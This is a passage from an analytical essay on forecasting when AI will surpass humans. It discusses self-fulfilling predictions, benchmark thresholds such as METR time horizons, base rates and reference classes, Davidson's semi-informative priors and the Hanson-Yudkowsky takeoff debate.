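months. An announcement of 48 months alarms nobody, and the level arrives after 24. But a forecaster who therefore announces 24 is also wrong, because the announcement causes a delay and the level arrives after 36. The correct public prediction is 32 months, since $48 - 32/2 = 32$.

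The proof is short when there is only one number to predict. When the prediction $p$ is at the lower limit, the outcome $R$ can't be below it, and when $p$ is at the upper limit, $R$ can't be above it. So if $R$ has no jumps, it must equal $p$ at one of the limits or somewhere between them.

The conditions matter in practice because rules with sharp thresholds can make the outcome jump. If governments impose a pause whenever the announced time is below 36 months, the level might arrive after 48 months with the pause and after 24 without it. Announcing less than 36 months then leads to 48, and announcing anything else leads to 24, so no announced date is correct. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, has a threshold that the company meets if it observes or *expects* progress at twice the old rate, plausibly because of AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's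 Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed this threshold in July. In its amended securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

There can also be several correct predictions. A prediction that Merton's bank will survive comes true if everyone believes it, and so does a prediction that it will fail. Grunberg and Modigliani proved only that a correct prediction exists. To find one, a forecaster would have to know how people will react, and there is little record of how AI companies and governments react to forecasts like these.

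### Proposals to slow down

In September 2026, Brinsa reports, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down because AI was doing more and more of the work of developing new AI systems. Two months later, METR published its estimate that the pace had doubled. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) puts this contrast in its headline. Anthropic writes that it would expect its measurements of AI's role in research to shift if companies coordinated on the pace of development. Pachocki's proposal for common limits based on perplexity would have a similar effect if companies adopted it.

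An agreement of this kind would change the odds for any date. Suppose the chance that AI reaches some level by the end of 2028 is 60% without an agreement and 15% with one. If an agreement has a 30% chance, the overall probability is $0.7 \times 60\% + 0.3 \times 15\%$, or 46.5%. If the chance of an agreement rises to 50%, the overall probability falls to 37.5%, even with no new information about AI. When a forecaster publishes only the overall figure, readers can't tell whether a later change came from the technology or from politics.

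The effect of a pause also depends on which inputs it stops. If companies stopped large training runs for a year but kept buying chips and improving their algorithms, they could make up much of the lost ground when training resumed. The trend would then behave much like a deterministic one in the statistical sense. A halt to new chip factories would cause a more lasting delay, because the chips not made that year would still be missing afterwards.

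Tadepalli argues that his explanation of Anthropic's acceleration supports rules that restrict compute for research, because companies would then find it harder to turn faster researchers into faster progress. Such rules would delay progress less if extra labour can largely make up for experiments that companies lack the compute to run, as a weak compute bottleneck in Davidson's second stage would imply.

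## When a rising score would mean that AI surpasses humans

Even if spending, chips and research keep a capability curve on trend, extrapolating the curve only predicts a score. To predict that AI will surpass humans, one also needs a claim about how high the score must be for that to happen. For example, Amodei thinks that AI could be better than nearly everyone at nearly everything soon after 2027, according to MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026). Predicting that event from a capability curve would require specifying the score at which AI is that capable.

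Suppose a score stands at $x_0$ today and doubles every $T$ months. If the event happens when the score reaches a threshold $H$, the waiting time is

$$t = T \log_2 \frac{H}{x_0}.$$

The measurements give $T$ and $x_0$, but not $H$. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* treats tenfold yearly growth in time horizons as a sign that AGI is about three years away, which makes sense only if the ability to do tasks of some particular length amounts to AGI. Many readers of METR's chart never ask what that length is. According to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), technology optimists cite the chart as evidence that AGI is close, although it doesn't even measure how many jobs AI can displace.

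Yudkowsky and Soares object to extrapolation because $H$ is unknown. In *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?*, they write that nobody can work out $H$ in advance, so all anyone can do is "run the AI and find out". This is why their book, which argues that superintelligence would be deadly, doesn't use graphs to predict when it will arrive.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, is more hopeful about this kind of inference. In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, he compares it to watching a pot of water that has warmed from 70 to 150 degrees Fahrenheit. Nothing is bubbling yet, but anyone who knows that water boils at 212 can predict that it will boil. We know the boiling point because people have boiled water before. Karnofsky looks for a similar threshold in the size and cost of AI models, because he thinks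 experts would fiercely dispute any scale of AI ability. One difficulty with such a scale is that computers beat the best humans at chess long before they could reliably tell photographs of dogs from photographs of cats.

If the score grows exponentially, a large uncertainty about $H$ can produce a fairly small uncertainty about the date. Suppose one person thinks AI will surpass humans when its time horizon reaches a month, and another thinks the horizon must reach ten years. Their thresholds differ by a factor of 120, but at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, their predicted dates differ by only about two years.

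But this works only if some horizon on METR's tasks corresponds to the event. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (Ho, 2025) gives an example from Tamay Besiroglu. If METR had measured horizons in chess, computers of the early 1990s would have had horizons of hours or days. No chess horizon, however long, would have meant that computers could do office work. A main contributor to METR's original paper also wrote for METR that there is a good argument for giving AGI an infinite time horizon, in which case no finite $H$ would be high enough.

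Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has equal steps the way a thermometer does. On a test of making scientific discoveries, for example, going from 0% to 1% might change the world more than going from 50% to 99%. A higher score is still evidence that a model is better, but a score of 80% doesn't mean that 80% of the work is done.

### How the wording changes the date

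Even experts who directly forecast when AI will surpass humans give very different answers to what looks like the same question. In the 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for the automation of every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second date should follow soon after the first.

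An earlier survey of 352 researchers, published in 2017, had the same odd result. Karnofsky gives its medians as about 2061 for machines being better than humans at every task and about 2138 for every occupation being "fully automatable". Slow adoption by companies shouldn't explain the difference, because an occupation can be fully automatable before any company automates it. The researchers also put the automation of AI research at about 2104, more than 40 years after their date for every task.

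The survey assigned the wordings at random, so the gap can't come from asking pessimists one question and optimists the other. Karnofsky concludes that the researchers weren't thinking very hard. Perhaps they also pictured different things: a list of separate tasks for one question, and a nurse's or a judge's whole job for the other. By 2023, the date for tasks had moved 14 years earlier, to 2047, and the date for occupations 22 years earlier, to 2116, which still left 69 years between them. Quoting only 2047 as the expert view omits the much later date for occupations.

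### Tasks that AI can't do yet

The unknown threshold is a problem for people who extrapolate a curve to predict when superintelligence will arrive. Many economists use trends differently. They assume that AI will do the same things it does now, only better and more cheaply, and conclude that its effects will be modest.

Erdil's *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Epoch AI, 2025) gives examples of failed attempts to judge AI's future from its current abilities. In 2013 Frey and Osborne assumed that computers could do only what programmers could specify in rules. Later that decade, when most successful systems learned to predict labels from examples, economists described AI as cheap prediction. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could do that left out answering questions, generating images, programming and mathematics.

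Erdil mainly argues against the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in 2024 that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. Erdil reconstructs the estimate roughly as follows. Language models can help with 20% of tasks, weighted by wages, and automating 23% of those is worth the cost, which leaves 4.6% of tasks. Costs on these tasks fall by 15%, which raises productivity there by 17.6%. Multiplying 4.6% by 17.6% gives an overall gain of about 0.8%. The 20% figure reflects what language models could do at the time. Tripling it to 60% would raise the result only to 2.4%, so Erdil's objection depends on the other numbers changing too, as they would if AI became cheap enough to use on most tasks it can do.

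Erdil accepts that trends are often the better guide to tasks AI already does with minimal competence. For other tasks, he starts from the human brain, which shows that a system with certain resources can do them. He estimates that running a brain takes about $10^{15}$ operations per second, and that training one until the age of 30 takes about $10^{24}$ operations. AI developers already have this much computing power. They lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's, which evolution found with a search of at most $10^{45}$ operations.

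He then assumes that the computing power developers need for the search is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between what they have already used, perhaps $10^{30}$, and $10^{45}$. If their total grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of those fifteen orders of magnitude, which gives a 20% chance of success. He halves this to 10% because the model could be wrong, then argues that the true figure is significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power. The calculation gives a threshold, but it is measured in computing power, and the 20% comes almost entirely from assuming that all orders of magnitude are equally likely.

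### Freelance projects

Erdil named remote work as a field where extrapolation would fail. He wrote that AI would do very badly on any good test of it, and that extending those scores in a straight line might put mastery decades or centuries away. Seven months later, in October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues published such a test, the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often an AI agent's work on a freelance project is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects.

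In April 2026, MIT FutureTech still described AI as failing at 95% or more of remote freelance projects. If the best agent had reached 5% by then, a straight line through that score and the earlier one would have reached 41% in 2033. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Fitting the line to the logarithm of the odds, which straightens an S-shaped curve, would have predicted only about 11% for that month. Anthropic's table lists about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so one new model accounts for about half of the latest score.

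It is harder to tell how far a score of 41.3% is from surpassing humans, because a typical professional could score anywhere from 50% to 100% on this index. If judges compared the work of two equally good freelancers, each would count as at least as good as the other at least half of the time, and more often if the judges sometimes saw no difference. An agent could also match professionals on most projects and produce useless work on the rest, which no careful freelancer would do.

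### What OpenAI's agents do for its own staff

A freelance project comes with a brief written for an outsider, but much of what a worker inside a company needs to know isn't written down. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports how the company's agents do on research tasks that its own staff give them. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46% without help in October 2026, up from 23% in March.

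Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the tasks that involved writing code for running models. They were also expensive, and the heaviest users spent up to \$23,000 a day. Cost matters under a definition like the survey's, which requires machines to be cheaper than people as well as better.

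Staff choose which tasks to hand over, so these percentages are not a clean measure of ability. If researchers gave the agents harder work as the models improved, the rise from 23% to 46% understates the progress. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both reports can be true, because an agent can do some tasks that take days and still fail at half of those that take three hours.

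### Checking Naam's comparison

From these data and similar figures from Google, Naam finds that horizons inferred from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long as internal ones at 80% success. Both ratios compare the same models, and the ratio of 33 implies a benchmark horizon of just under nine hours. Naam also compares the internal horizons with an estimate of 26.7 hours for the best model on 1 September, which gives ratios of 133 and 177.

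The larger gaps are hard to believe. Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was four to ten times as long as its 80% horizon, depending on how the curve is fitted. At those ratios, a model with an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would have a 50% horizon of more than 100 hours, but METR measured about 40 for GPT-6 Astra. Naam's conversion also extrapolated beyond the range of METR's older tasks, on which METR considered anything above 16 hours unreliable. The 33-fold gap is more credible because an 80% horizon of nine hours is plausible for GPT-6 Astra.

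OpenAI's figures also allow a comparison at 50% success. A logistic curve that passes through 80% at 16 minutes and 46% at three hours reaches 50% at about 2.3 hours. On METR's tasks, GPT-6 Astra reaches 50% at 40 hours, which is 17 times as long. The comparison is rough, since OpenAI's staff may have used other models too, but it suggests that the gap is large at both success rates.

Naam lists three objections to his argument. One is that the Epoch Capabilities Index may not be the right measure to start from, but the check at 50% doesn't use the index. Another is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies whose data he has. Its best public model roughly ties with OpenAI's on the index, but Anthropic's unreleased models could be further ahead, and Naam criticises the company for not publishing comparable data.

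The remaining objection is that some of the tasks may be impossible, for instance because a file is missing. If 15% are, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the possible tasks to succeed at 80% of all tasks. With a $\beta$ of 0.6, its horizon at 94% is only a tenth of its horizon at 80%. Impossible tasks could therefore produce much of a 33-fold gap even if the agents were no worse. They have less effect at 50%, where the agent would have to succeed at 59% of the possible tasks. Its horizon would then shrink by less than half, so most of the 17-fold gap would remain.

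METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found a similarly large gap between kinds of work. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or web pages were about 50 times shorter than those for software, mathematics and science questions. The doubling times were similar, so computer use was roughly two years behind. If the horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks doubles every 3.6 months, as on METR's tasks, a 33-fold gap is a delay of about 18 months.

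Naam infers from the slow growth between June and October that the gap is widening, but OpenAI's longer record suggests otherwise. If success falls with task length as steeply as on the curve above, the rise from 23% to 46% between March and October means the horizon grew about fivefold, doubling every three months, slightly faster than METR's trend. Most of the gain may have come before June, or the agents may have become more capable without becoming much more reliable. Either way, Naam's conclusion depends on which months and success rate one picks.

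Ho explained in 2025 why such gaps exist, using email as his example. Most emails take less than an hour to write, yet AI with a one-hour time horizon hadn't taken over the job, because a good reply often depends on an earlier conversation or on what the sender wants. METR also notes that some tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, and that doubling the time horizon doesn't double the amount of automation. As failures become rarer, they may also become more complicated and take people longer to fix.

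### Work that nobody can check automatically

Most of the steep curves come from tasks with checkable answers. Developers can train a model on these tasks by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when a program confirms its answer. This is much harder when success is vague or takes years to show, as with choosing a research direction. Benchmarks with automatic scoring therefore tend to measure the work that developers can most easily train models to do.

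In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues at METR tried to measure the other kind by including tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers didn't consider any of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But METR also rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Presumably a design can pass a minimum standard without METR wanting to use it. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish.

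Anthropic obtained a similar result for judging research ideas. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to rate research proposals that Claude wrote, let them discuss their disagreements, and kept 92 pairs on which they had strong preferences. Human researchers agree with the preferred choice an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 did so 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. With 92 pairs, the 95% interval around the model's score is about ten points either way, so the model was clearly worse than the researchers and perhaps no better than guessing.

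Tests like this could show that AI has caught up with experts, but not that it has surpassed them, because the correct answer is whatever the researchers preferred. A model with better judgement would lose points whenever it correctly disagreed with them. To show that the model was better, somebody would have to carry out the proposals and see which worked, which could take years.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. They think AI is transformative and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they expect its effects to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by what AI can do, and they call the opposite view "technological determinism". If they are right, there is a gap between ability and effect as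 well as between score and ability, since AI could be better than people at a job for years before it changed how anyone did that job.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, expects AI to move from one kind of task to the other much more quickly. It distinguishes a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which a company would rather keep than all its human researchers, from top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. According to Tadepalli, the group's model treats the step from SAR to TED-AI as just another milestone of AI research, so evidence that AI is speeding up this research also moves the forecast for TED-AI earlier.

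Tadepalli disagrees about the evidence. METR's findings at Anthropic concern the automation of AI research, and people who expect TED-AI to take a long time mostly doubt the later step from automated research to TED-AI. They think AI will need data from other fields, which faster research on algorithms doesn't produce. A model can run thousands of coding experiments overnight, but it can't test overnight whether a company's new strategy will succeed in five years. Tadepalli finds this obstacle plausible but says he hasn't thought about it enough to take a side.

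The AI Futures Project's assumption also has some support, because people become experts with far less data than AI models use. Better learning algorithms must therefore be possible, and a superhuman AI researcher might find them. With those algorithms, AI would need about as much experience of a field as a human expert has, instead of thousands of times as much. Some of that experience would still take time to collect, and nobody has measured how much of it AI would need.

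METR found that models improved within a year at designing tests of AI, a task that no program can score. This is evidence against a fixed barrier between checkable and open-ended tasks. But designing these tests is part of AI research, so the improvement is better evidence of progress toward a superhuman AI researcher than of AI soon matching top experts in law, medicine or management.

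## Reference classes and base rates

Nobody knows how long AI would take to get from automated research to expert judgement in every field. A forecaster can set such details aside and ask how often something similar has happened. The past cases are the reference class, and the share of them in which the event happened is the base rate. If 30 of 100 comparable bridges opened late, the base rate of late opening is 30%.

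### One event, many classes

The main difficulty with base rates is that one case can belong to several reference classes with different frequencies. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The logician John Venn described it in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but benefits nine out of ten people with tuberculosis, and a doctor is deciding whether to send John Smith, who is English and has tuberculosis. Both frequencies can be correct, but Smith's chance of benefiting is about 10% by the first and 90% by the second.

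Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For Smith, that would be English people with tuberculosis, if those statistics are available. But narrower classes have fewer members, and the narrowest one that contains Smith contains only Smith. Because he hasn't gone to Madeira yet, that class provides no statistics. Someone still has to decide when a class is narrow enough and its statistics are reliable enough.

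Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of the problem arise under all the main interpretations of probability, from those that define it as a frequency to those that treat it as a degree of belief. He suggests treating every probability as conditional. Smith's chance given that he is English and his chance given that he has tuberculosis are then different quantities that don't contradict each other. Hájek concedes that this doesn't tell the doctor which of them to act on.

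*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can greatly reduce the problem for people who make many predictions at once, though not for an individual case. An insurer with a million customers can check its predictions for smokers, for farmers and for smokers who farm, and correct whichever are wrong. Whether AI will surpass humans is an individual case, since it can happen at most once.

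### Textbooks and railways

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was on a team in Israel writing a school textbook on decision-making. When he asked his teammates how long it would take, they all said about two years, including Seymour Fox, an expert on curricula. Kahneman then asked Fox about similar teams. According to *The outside view*, Fox said about 40% had never finished, and he couldn't think of any that had taken less than seven years or more than ten. He rated their own team slightly below average. The book took eight years, and nobody ever used it.

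Kahneman and Dan Lovallo discussed such errors in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993). People who take the inside view predict from the plan and the details of the case, while people who take the outside view ignore those details and use the statistics of similar cases. Kahneman explained in *McKinsey Quarterly* that a plan can fail in many ways, most of them too unlikely to anticipate, but something will probably go wrong in a big project. If twenty independent obstacles each have a 5% chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is 64%.

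Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large building projects, developed the outside view into a planning method. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) describes its three steps: choosing a class of similar past projects, finding the distribution of their outcomes, and placing the new project in that distribution. The British transport ministry adopted figures based on such distributions in 2004. A rail project with a basic estimate of £100 million needed a budget of £140 million for an even chance of staying within it, and £157 million for an 80% chance. The American Planning Association endorsed the method a year later. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) says that it has proved more accurate than conventional forecasting. That is the judgement of its leading advocate, but there are good reasons to expect the method to work for railways. Dozens of finished lines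 exist, their overruns are all measured in the same way, and planners of new lines are probably as optimistic as their predecessors.

### Seventy years without success

There are no finished cases of AGI, so the simplest base rate is zero successes in however many years people have tried. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to get a probability from such a record. Suppose each year brings AGI with the same unknown probability $p$, and that every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start. The chance of $n$ years without success is $(1-p)^n$, which averages to $1/(n+1)$ over all values of $p$. Dividing the chance of $n+m$ such years by the chance of $n$ gives the chance that the next $m$ years also bring no success:

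$$\frac{1/(n+m+1)}{1/(n+1)} = \frac{n+1}{n+m+1}.$$

AI research is usually dated from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Seventy years without AGI give a 71/81 chance that the next ten will also pass without it, and so a 12% chance that it arrives in that time. But the count could also start in 2012, when a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and much of the field changed its methods. Fourteen years without AGI give a 15/25 chance of ten more without it, and so a 40% chance that it arrives.

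Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) is the fullest attempt to improve on this calculation. Davidson imagines somebody who went into isolation in 1956 and has since learned only what resources were devoted to AI each year and that AGI doesn't exist yet. Under Laplace's rule, this person would have begun with a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% within ten years. Counting in months instead of years would have raised the ten-year figure to 99%.

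Davidson therefore replaces the initial chance of 1/2 with a much smaller one, $1/N$. In his basic version, the chance of no success in the next $m$ years becomes

$$\frac{N+n-1}{N+n+m-1},$$

which is Laplace's rule if $N$ is 2. Starting from the end of 2020, Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, while Davidson's preferred $N$ of 300 gives 4%.

A large $N$ also makes the starting date almost irrelevant, because somebody who expected AGI to take centuries learns little from a few decades of failure. With $N$ at 300, the chance of AGI in the ten years after 2026 is 2.6% counting from 1956 and 3.1% counting from 2012. But the result then depends on $N$, which Davidson chose using four reference classes.

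| Reference class | Implied chance of success in the first year |
| --- | --- |
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | above 1/3,000, with 1/300 as a cautious estimate and 1/50 as an optimistic one |
| Transformative technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100 |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | below 1/130 |
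| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 |

He considers all four arguments fairly weak. The class he finds most relevant, ambitious technologies, rests on a list of 11 successful achievements that took a median of 75 years, with no failures included. The mathematical conjectures have the best data but resemble AGI least. Their rate also comes from a time when people solved them without AI. That condition no longer holds, as Alpöge showed in November 2026 by finding a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. A base rate is a trend in Popper's sense, so it can change when the conditions it depends on change.

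Counting years may also be wrong, because the effort put into AI has grown enormously. Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036 rises from 4% to 8% if each 1% increase in total researcher-years counts as one attempt, and to 15% if each 1% increase in the largest amount of compute used to train a system does. He combined these versions, with some weight on AGI being impossible, into a central estimate of 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave between 1% and 18% for 2036.

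Some of those inputs are already out of date. Davidson gave slightly more than half the weight to the assumption that the most expensive training run in 2036 would cost only \$100 million, but Sam Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than that. Replacing that assumption entirely with Davidson's high assumption of \$100 billion, however, would raise the compute estimate only from 15% to 20%, and the overall estimate to about 10%.

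The person in isolation also doesn't know what AI has learned to do since 1956, which matters more. Davidson deliberately left out evidence about how close AI is to AGI because he wanted a starting point that people could then update. Five years later, according to Sarma and colleagues, the central estimates for AGI from prediction markets and compute-based models were in the 2030s. Definitions vary, but those estimates are far more optimistic about the technology than 8% by 2036. Anyone who quotes the 8% today as a forecast is ignoring the evidence that Davidson meant to add later.

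Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains the framework as a sequence of trials, each of which either produces AGI or doesn't. A commenter on the forum version of *Grokking* called the framework "useless", because AGI has no clear first trial whose chance of success could help estimate the chances of later ones. Davidson's defence is that the trials needn't be real. He also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. After a few decades, the yearly chance of success in these models was within a factor of 2 of the simple model's. But these models treat the number of remaining steps as unknown and allow that it could be one, while people who disagree about AGI mostly disagree about how many steps remain.

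Tom Davidson's recent work is about causes. An article from September 2026, listed on his Forethought page, argues that a shortage of data would slow an intelligence explosion but not prevent it.

### Rival classes for AI

Failed predictions of AGI don't by themselves show whether it is close or impossible, because predictions that it will arrive too early fail in either case. Predictions of powered flight, for example, failed until 1903. Sceptics often place AGI among failed technology predictions, and many predicted dates for it have passed. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. A useful base rate would require predictions about many technologies, including predictions that a technology would never work, and people who cite the failures rarely provide such a list.

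Others compare AI with general-purpose technologies such as steam power and electricity, which spread through the economy over decades. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and about half twenty years later. Adoption took this long partly because owners had to redesign their buildings to benefit. This history supports Kapoor and colleagues' expectation that organisations will limit the speed of AI's effects. It is much weaker evidence about when AI will be able to do the work. It could also mislead us about the effects, since AI, unlike electric motors, can help people plan a new factory.

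The economist Robin Hanson uses a third class, sudden increases in the growth rate of the whole economy. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) models two million years of world output as three periods of exponential growth. Output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming. In the industrial period, the doubling time is falling towards 6.3 years. Each jump between periods made growth more than a hundred times as fast. After another jump of similar size, the economy would double every one to three weeks.

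Hanson tested this approach by fitting models to data up to 1900. A version with four exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. The three-period version, which he prefers, predicted only 22-fold. Predicting when a new period will begin is harder. The three-period model gives six dates for the next jump, ranging from 1976 to 2120, depending on which earlier period one compares with and how one measures its length. Two of those dates have already passed. In the abstract of another version of the paper, Hanson writes that the history "weakly suggests" a new period within a century.

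"Weakly" seems right for a class with so few members, and it may not even be a class. Karnofsky points out in *A note on historical economic growth* (Cold Takes) that continuous acceleration could have produced the same history, in which case there were no separate jumps to count. Hanson's curves fit better than a hyperbola, with an average error of under 2% against 10%, but they also have more adjustable constants. *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), concludes more modestly that growth has sped up greatly over history, so somebody who doesn't understand why should give some probability to its happening again.

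### The dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the right comparisons are the origin of life and the arrival of humans. Each time, the process that produced improvements changed, first from chance to natural selection and later from natural selection to human thought. He expects an AI that redesigns itself to be another such change. He and Hanson debated this in a series of blog posts in 2008, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson estimated a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and took Yudkowsky's estimate to be over 10%.

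Yudkowsky accepts the outside view for projects like Kahneman's textbook, where the causes of delay are similar every time. He thinks it fails for something truly new, because people then argue about which past cases are similar. In such cases, he thinks we can only reason about causes and draw loose conclusions, such as that progress should speed up. His example is Moore's law, which has only been observed with human engineers. If the engineers' minds ran a million times faster, he would expect faster progress, no matter how many decades the old rate had lasted. Nobody has tested whether the trend is, in Woodward's terms, invariant under that change.

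Hanson replied that everything new resembles older things in some respects, and that which ones matter depends on the purpose. Someone hanging a hammer on the wall as decoration should compare its colour with that of other objects, while someone carrying it should compare its weight. For AI he prefers concepts that economists have tested on growing economies for decades, and he objects that Yudkowsky uses his own concepts, which few others have tried. Hanson's *Foom Debate, Again* adds a base rate. Over the last few million years, dozens of factors affecting growth have come and gone, but growth has increased suddenly and lastingly only three times. One more factor, such as AI's ability to redesign itself, is therefore unlikely to have that effect.

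Yudkowsky calls this kind of exchange "reference class tennis", because each side can always answer with a different class. He also objects that using one word for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI nearly assumes the conclusion. He is right that Hanson's class depends on a judgement about causes, that the events have a change in the growth rate in common. But his own method has no track record either. When he looked for a historical case in which reasoning about causes had beaten extrapolation across such a change, he couldn't think of one. Hanson himself gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that his series wouldn't continue roughly as before.

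So far, powerful AI has come from companies that spend billions of dollars, not from the cheap "project machine in a basement" that Hanson attributes to Yudkowsky. Hanson had expected computer emulations of human brains to come first, and they haven't. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later comparison of their incidental predictions, puts Hanson slightly ahead.

### The case against the phrase "outside view"

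Daniel Kokotajlo's *Taboo “Outside View”* opens with someone's remark that we must use the outside view for AGI because nobody has ever seen AGI take off. Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, calls this "exactly backwards" because the outside view would work much better if we had seen many AGI takeoffs.

Kokotajlo's main complaint is that "outside view" now covers too many methods. He heard people use it for extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several models, correcting for a suspected bias, and dismissing an idea because it sounded like science fiction. He guesses that only about 20% of uses involve a reference class. Methods that nobody has tested in the same way as Flyvbjerg's then gain credibility from the evidence for his. Kokotajlo recommends dropping both "outside view" and "inside view" and naming the method instead. He doesn't object to reference classes,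 and cites Davidson's four as a proper use.

One reviewer of the post thought this was too absolute, since people also misuse "truth" and "capitalism", and suggested asking speakers what they mean instead. Another reader still found the distinction useful, because some arguments start from patterns and others from mechanisms. Kokotajlo called the milder proposal very sensible but stood by his own. For AI, the milder version seems enough. Anyone who says that AGI is unlikely "on the outside view" should be able to name the reference class, count its members and say how many had the outcome in question. Hanson can do this, but his class has only three cases.

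### How long an unexplained trend lasts

A trend can also belong to a reference class, the class of all trends. Scott Alexander uses this class in Astral Codex Ten when he proposes that a trend nobody understands will last about as long again as it already has. He compares this to walking past a geyser. If a passerby reads on a sign that the geyser last erupted ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is quite likely. If it last erupted 100,000 years ago, the passerby would have to arrive at an extraordinary moment to see the next eruption.

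To get a formula, suppose that we are equally likely to be observing a trend at any point in its life. If it has lasted $T$ years, it ends within the next $t$ years only if more than a fraction $T/(T+t)$ of its life is already over. The chance of that is

$$\frac{t}{T+t}.$$

When $t$ equals $T$, this probability is one half, so the median remaining life is $T$. (The average is infinite, because a few trends last extremely long.) Alexander dates the current trend in AI from 2019. After seven years, the chance that it ends within the next two is 2/9, or 22%.

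The rule has had some success. In 1969 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. Under the rule, it had an even chance of standing for between 2.7 and 24 more years, and it fell after 20. But the rule would have done badly with von Foerster's population curve, which fitted two thousand years of estimates in 1960. The curve would have had a 1.5% chance (30/2,030) of failing within thirty years, and it failed. In 2004, just as a 22-year rise in processor speeds was ending, the rule would have put the chance of it ending within two years at 8%. These two cases are famous because the trends broke, so they don't show how often the rule fails. A proper test would need a list of trends chosen without regard to how they turned out.

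Even if the rule works on average, using it requires deciding when the trend began. The next table applies Alexander's rule and Laplace's to three possible starting dates.

| Counting from | Trend ends within two years | AGI arrives within ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2012, the breakthrough in image recognition | 12.5% | 40% |
| 2019, Alexander's date | 22% | 56% |
| 2024, the first reasoning models | 50% | 77% |

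The AI trend is at least 14 years old if we define it as the continuing improvement of neural networks, but about two years old if we define it as the faster growth in time horizons that METR measured with its newer tasks. Both starting dates are defensible, and the same AI models are evidence for both trends, but trends of such different ages belong to different reference classes.

Oddly, a later start date in the table makes it more likely both that progress will stop soon and that AGI will arrive soon. The two columns come from almost the same formula, in which whatever has gone on for a short time is likely to change soon. The formula can't determine whether the rapid progress or the absence of AGI will end. Counting 70 years without AGI implies a long wait, while counting seven years of rapid progress gives a median of seven more. At METR's latest doubling time, those seven years would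 make time horizons about ten million times as long.

A comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* raises the further difficulty that far more people think about the timing of AI today than in 1956. If their number grows exponentially until AGI arrives, about half of all the people who ever ask the question will ask it within the last doubling. The same applies to Alexander's rule. If the number of people who ask how long the AI trend will last doubles every year until it ends, a random person from that group has about an even chance of asking in the final year, however old the trend is. People who used this argument to conclude that the trend was in its final year were wrong in every earlier year, yet most of the people who ever use it will be right. The result again depends on the choice of reference class, in this case whether we count years or people.

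## From an extrapolated line to a forecast

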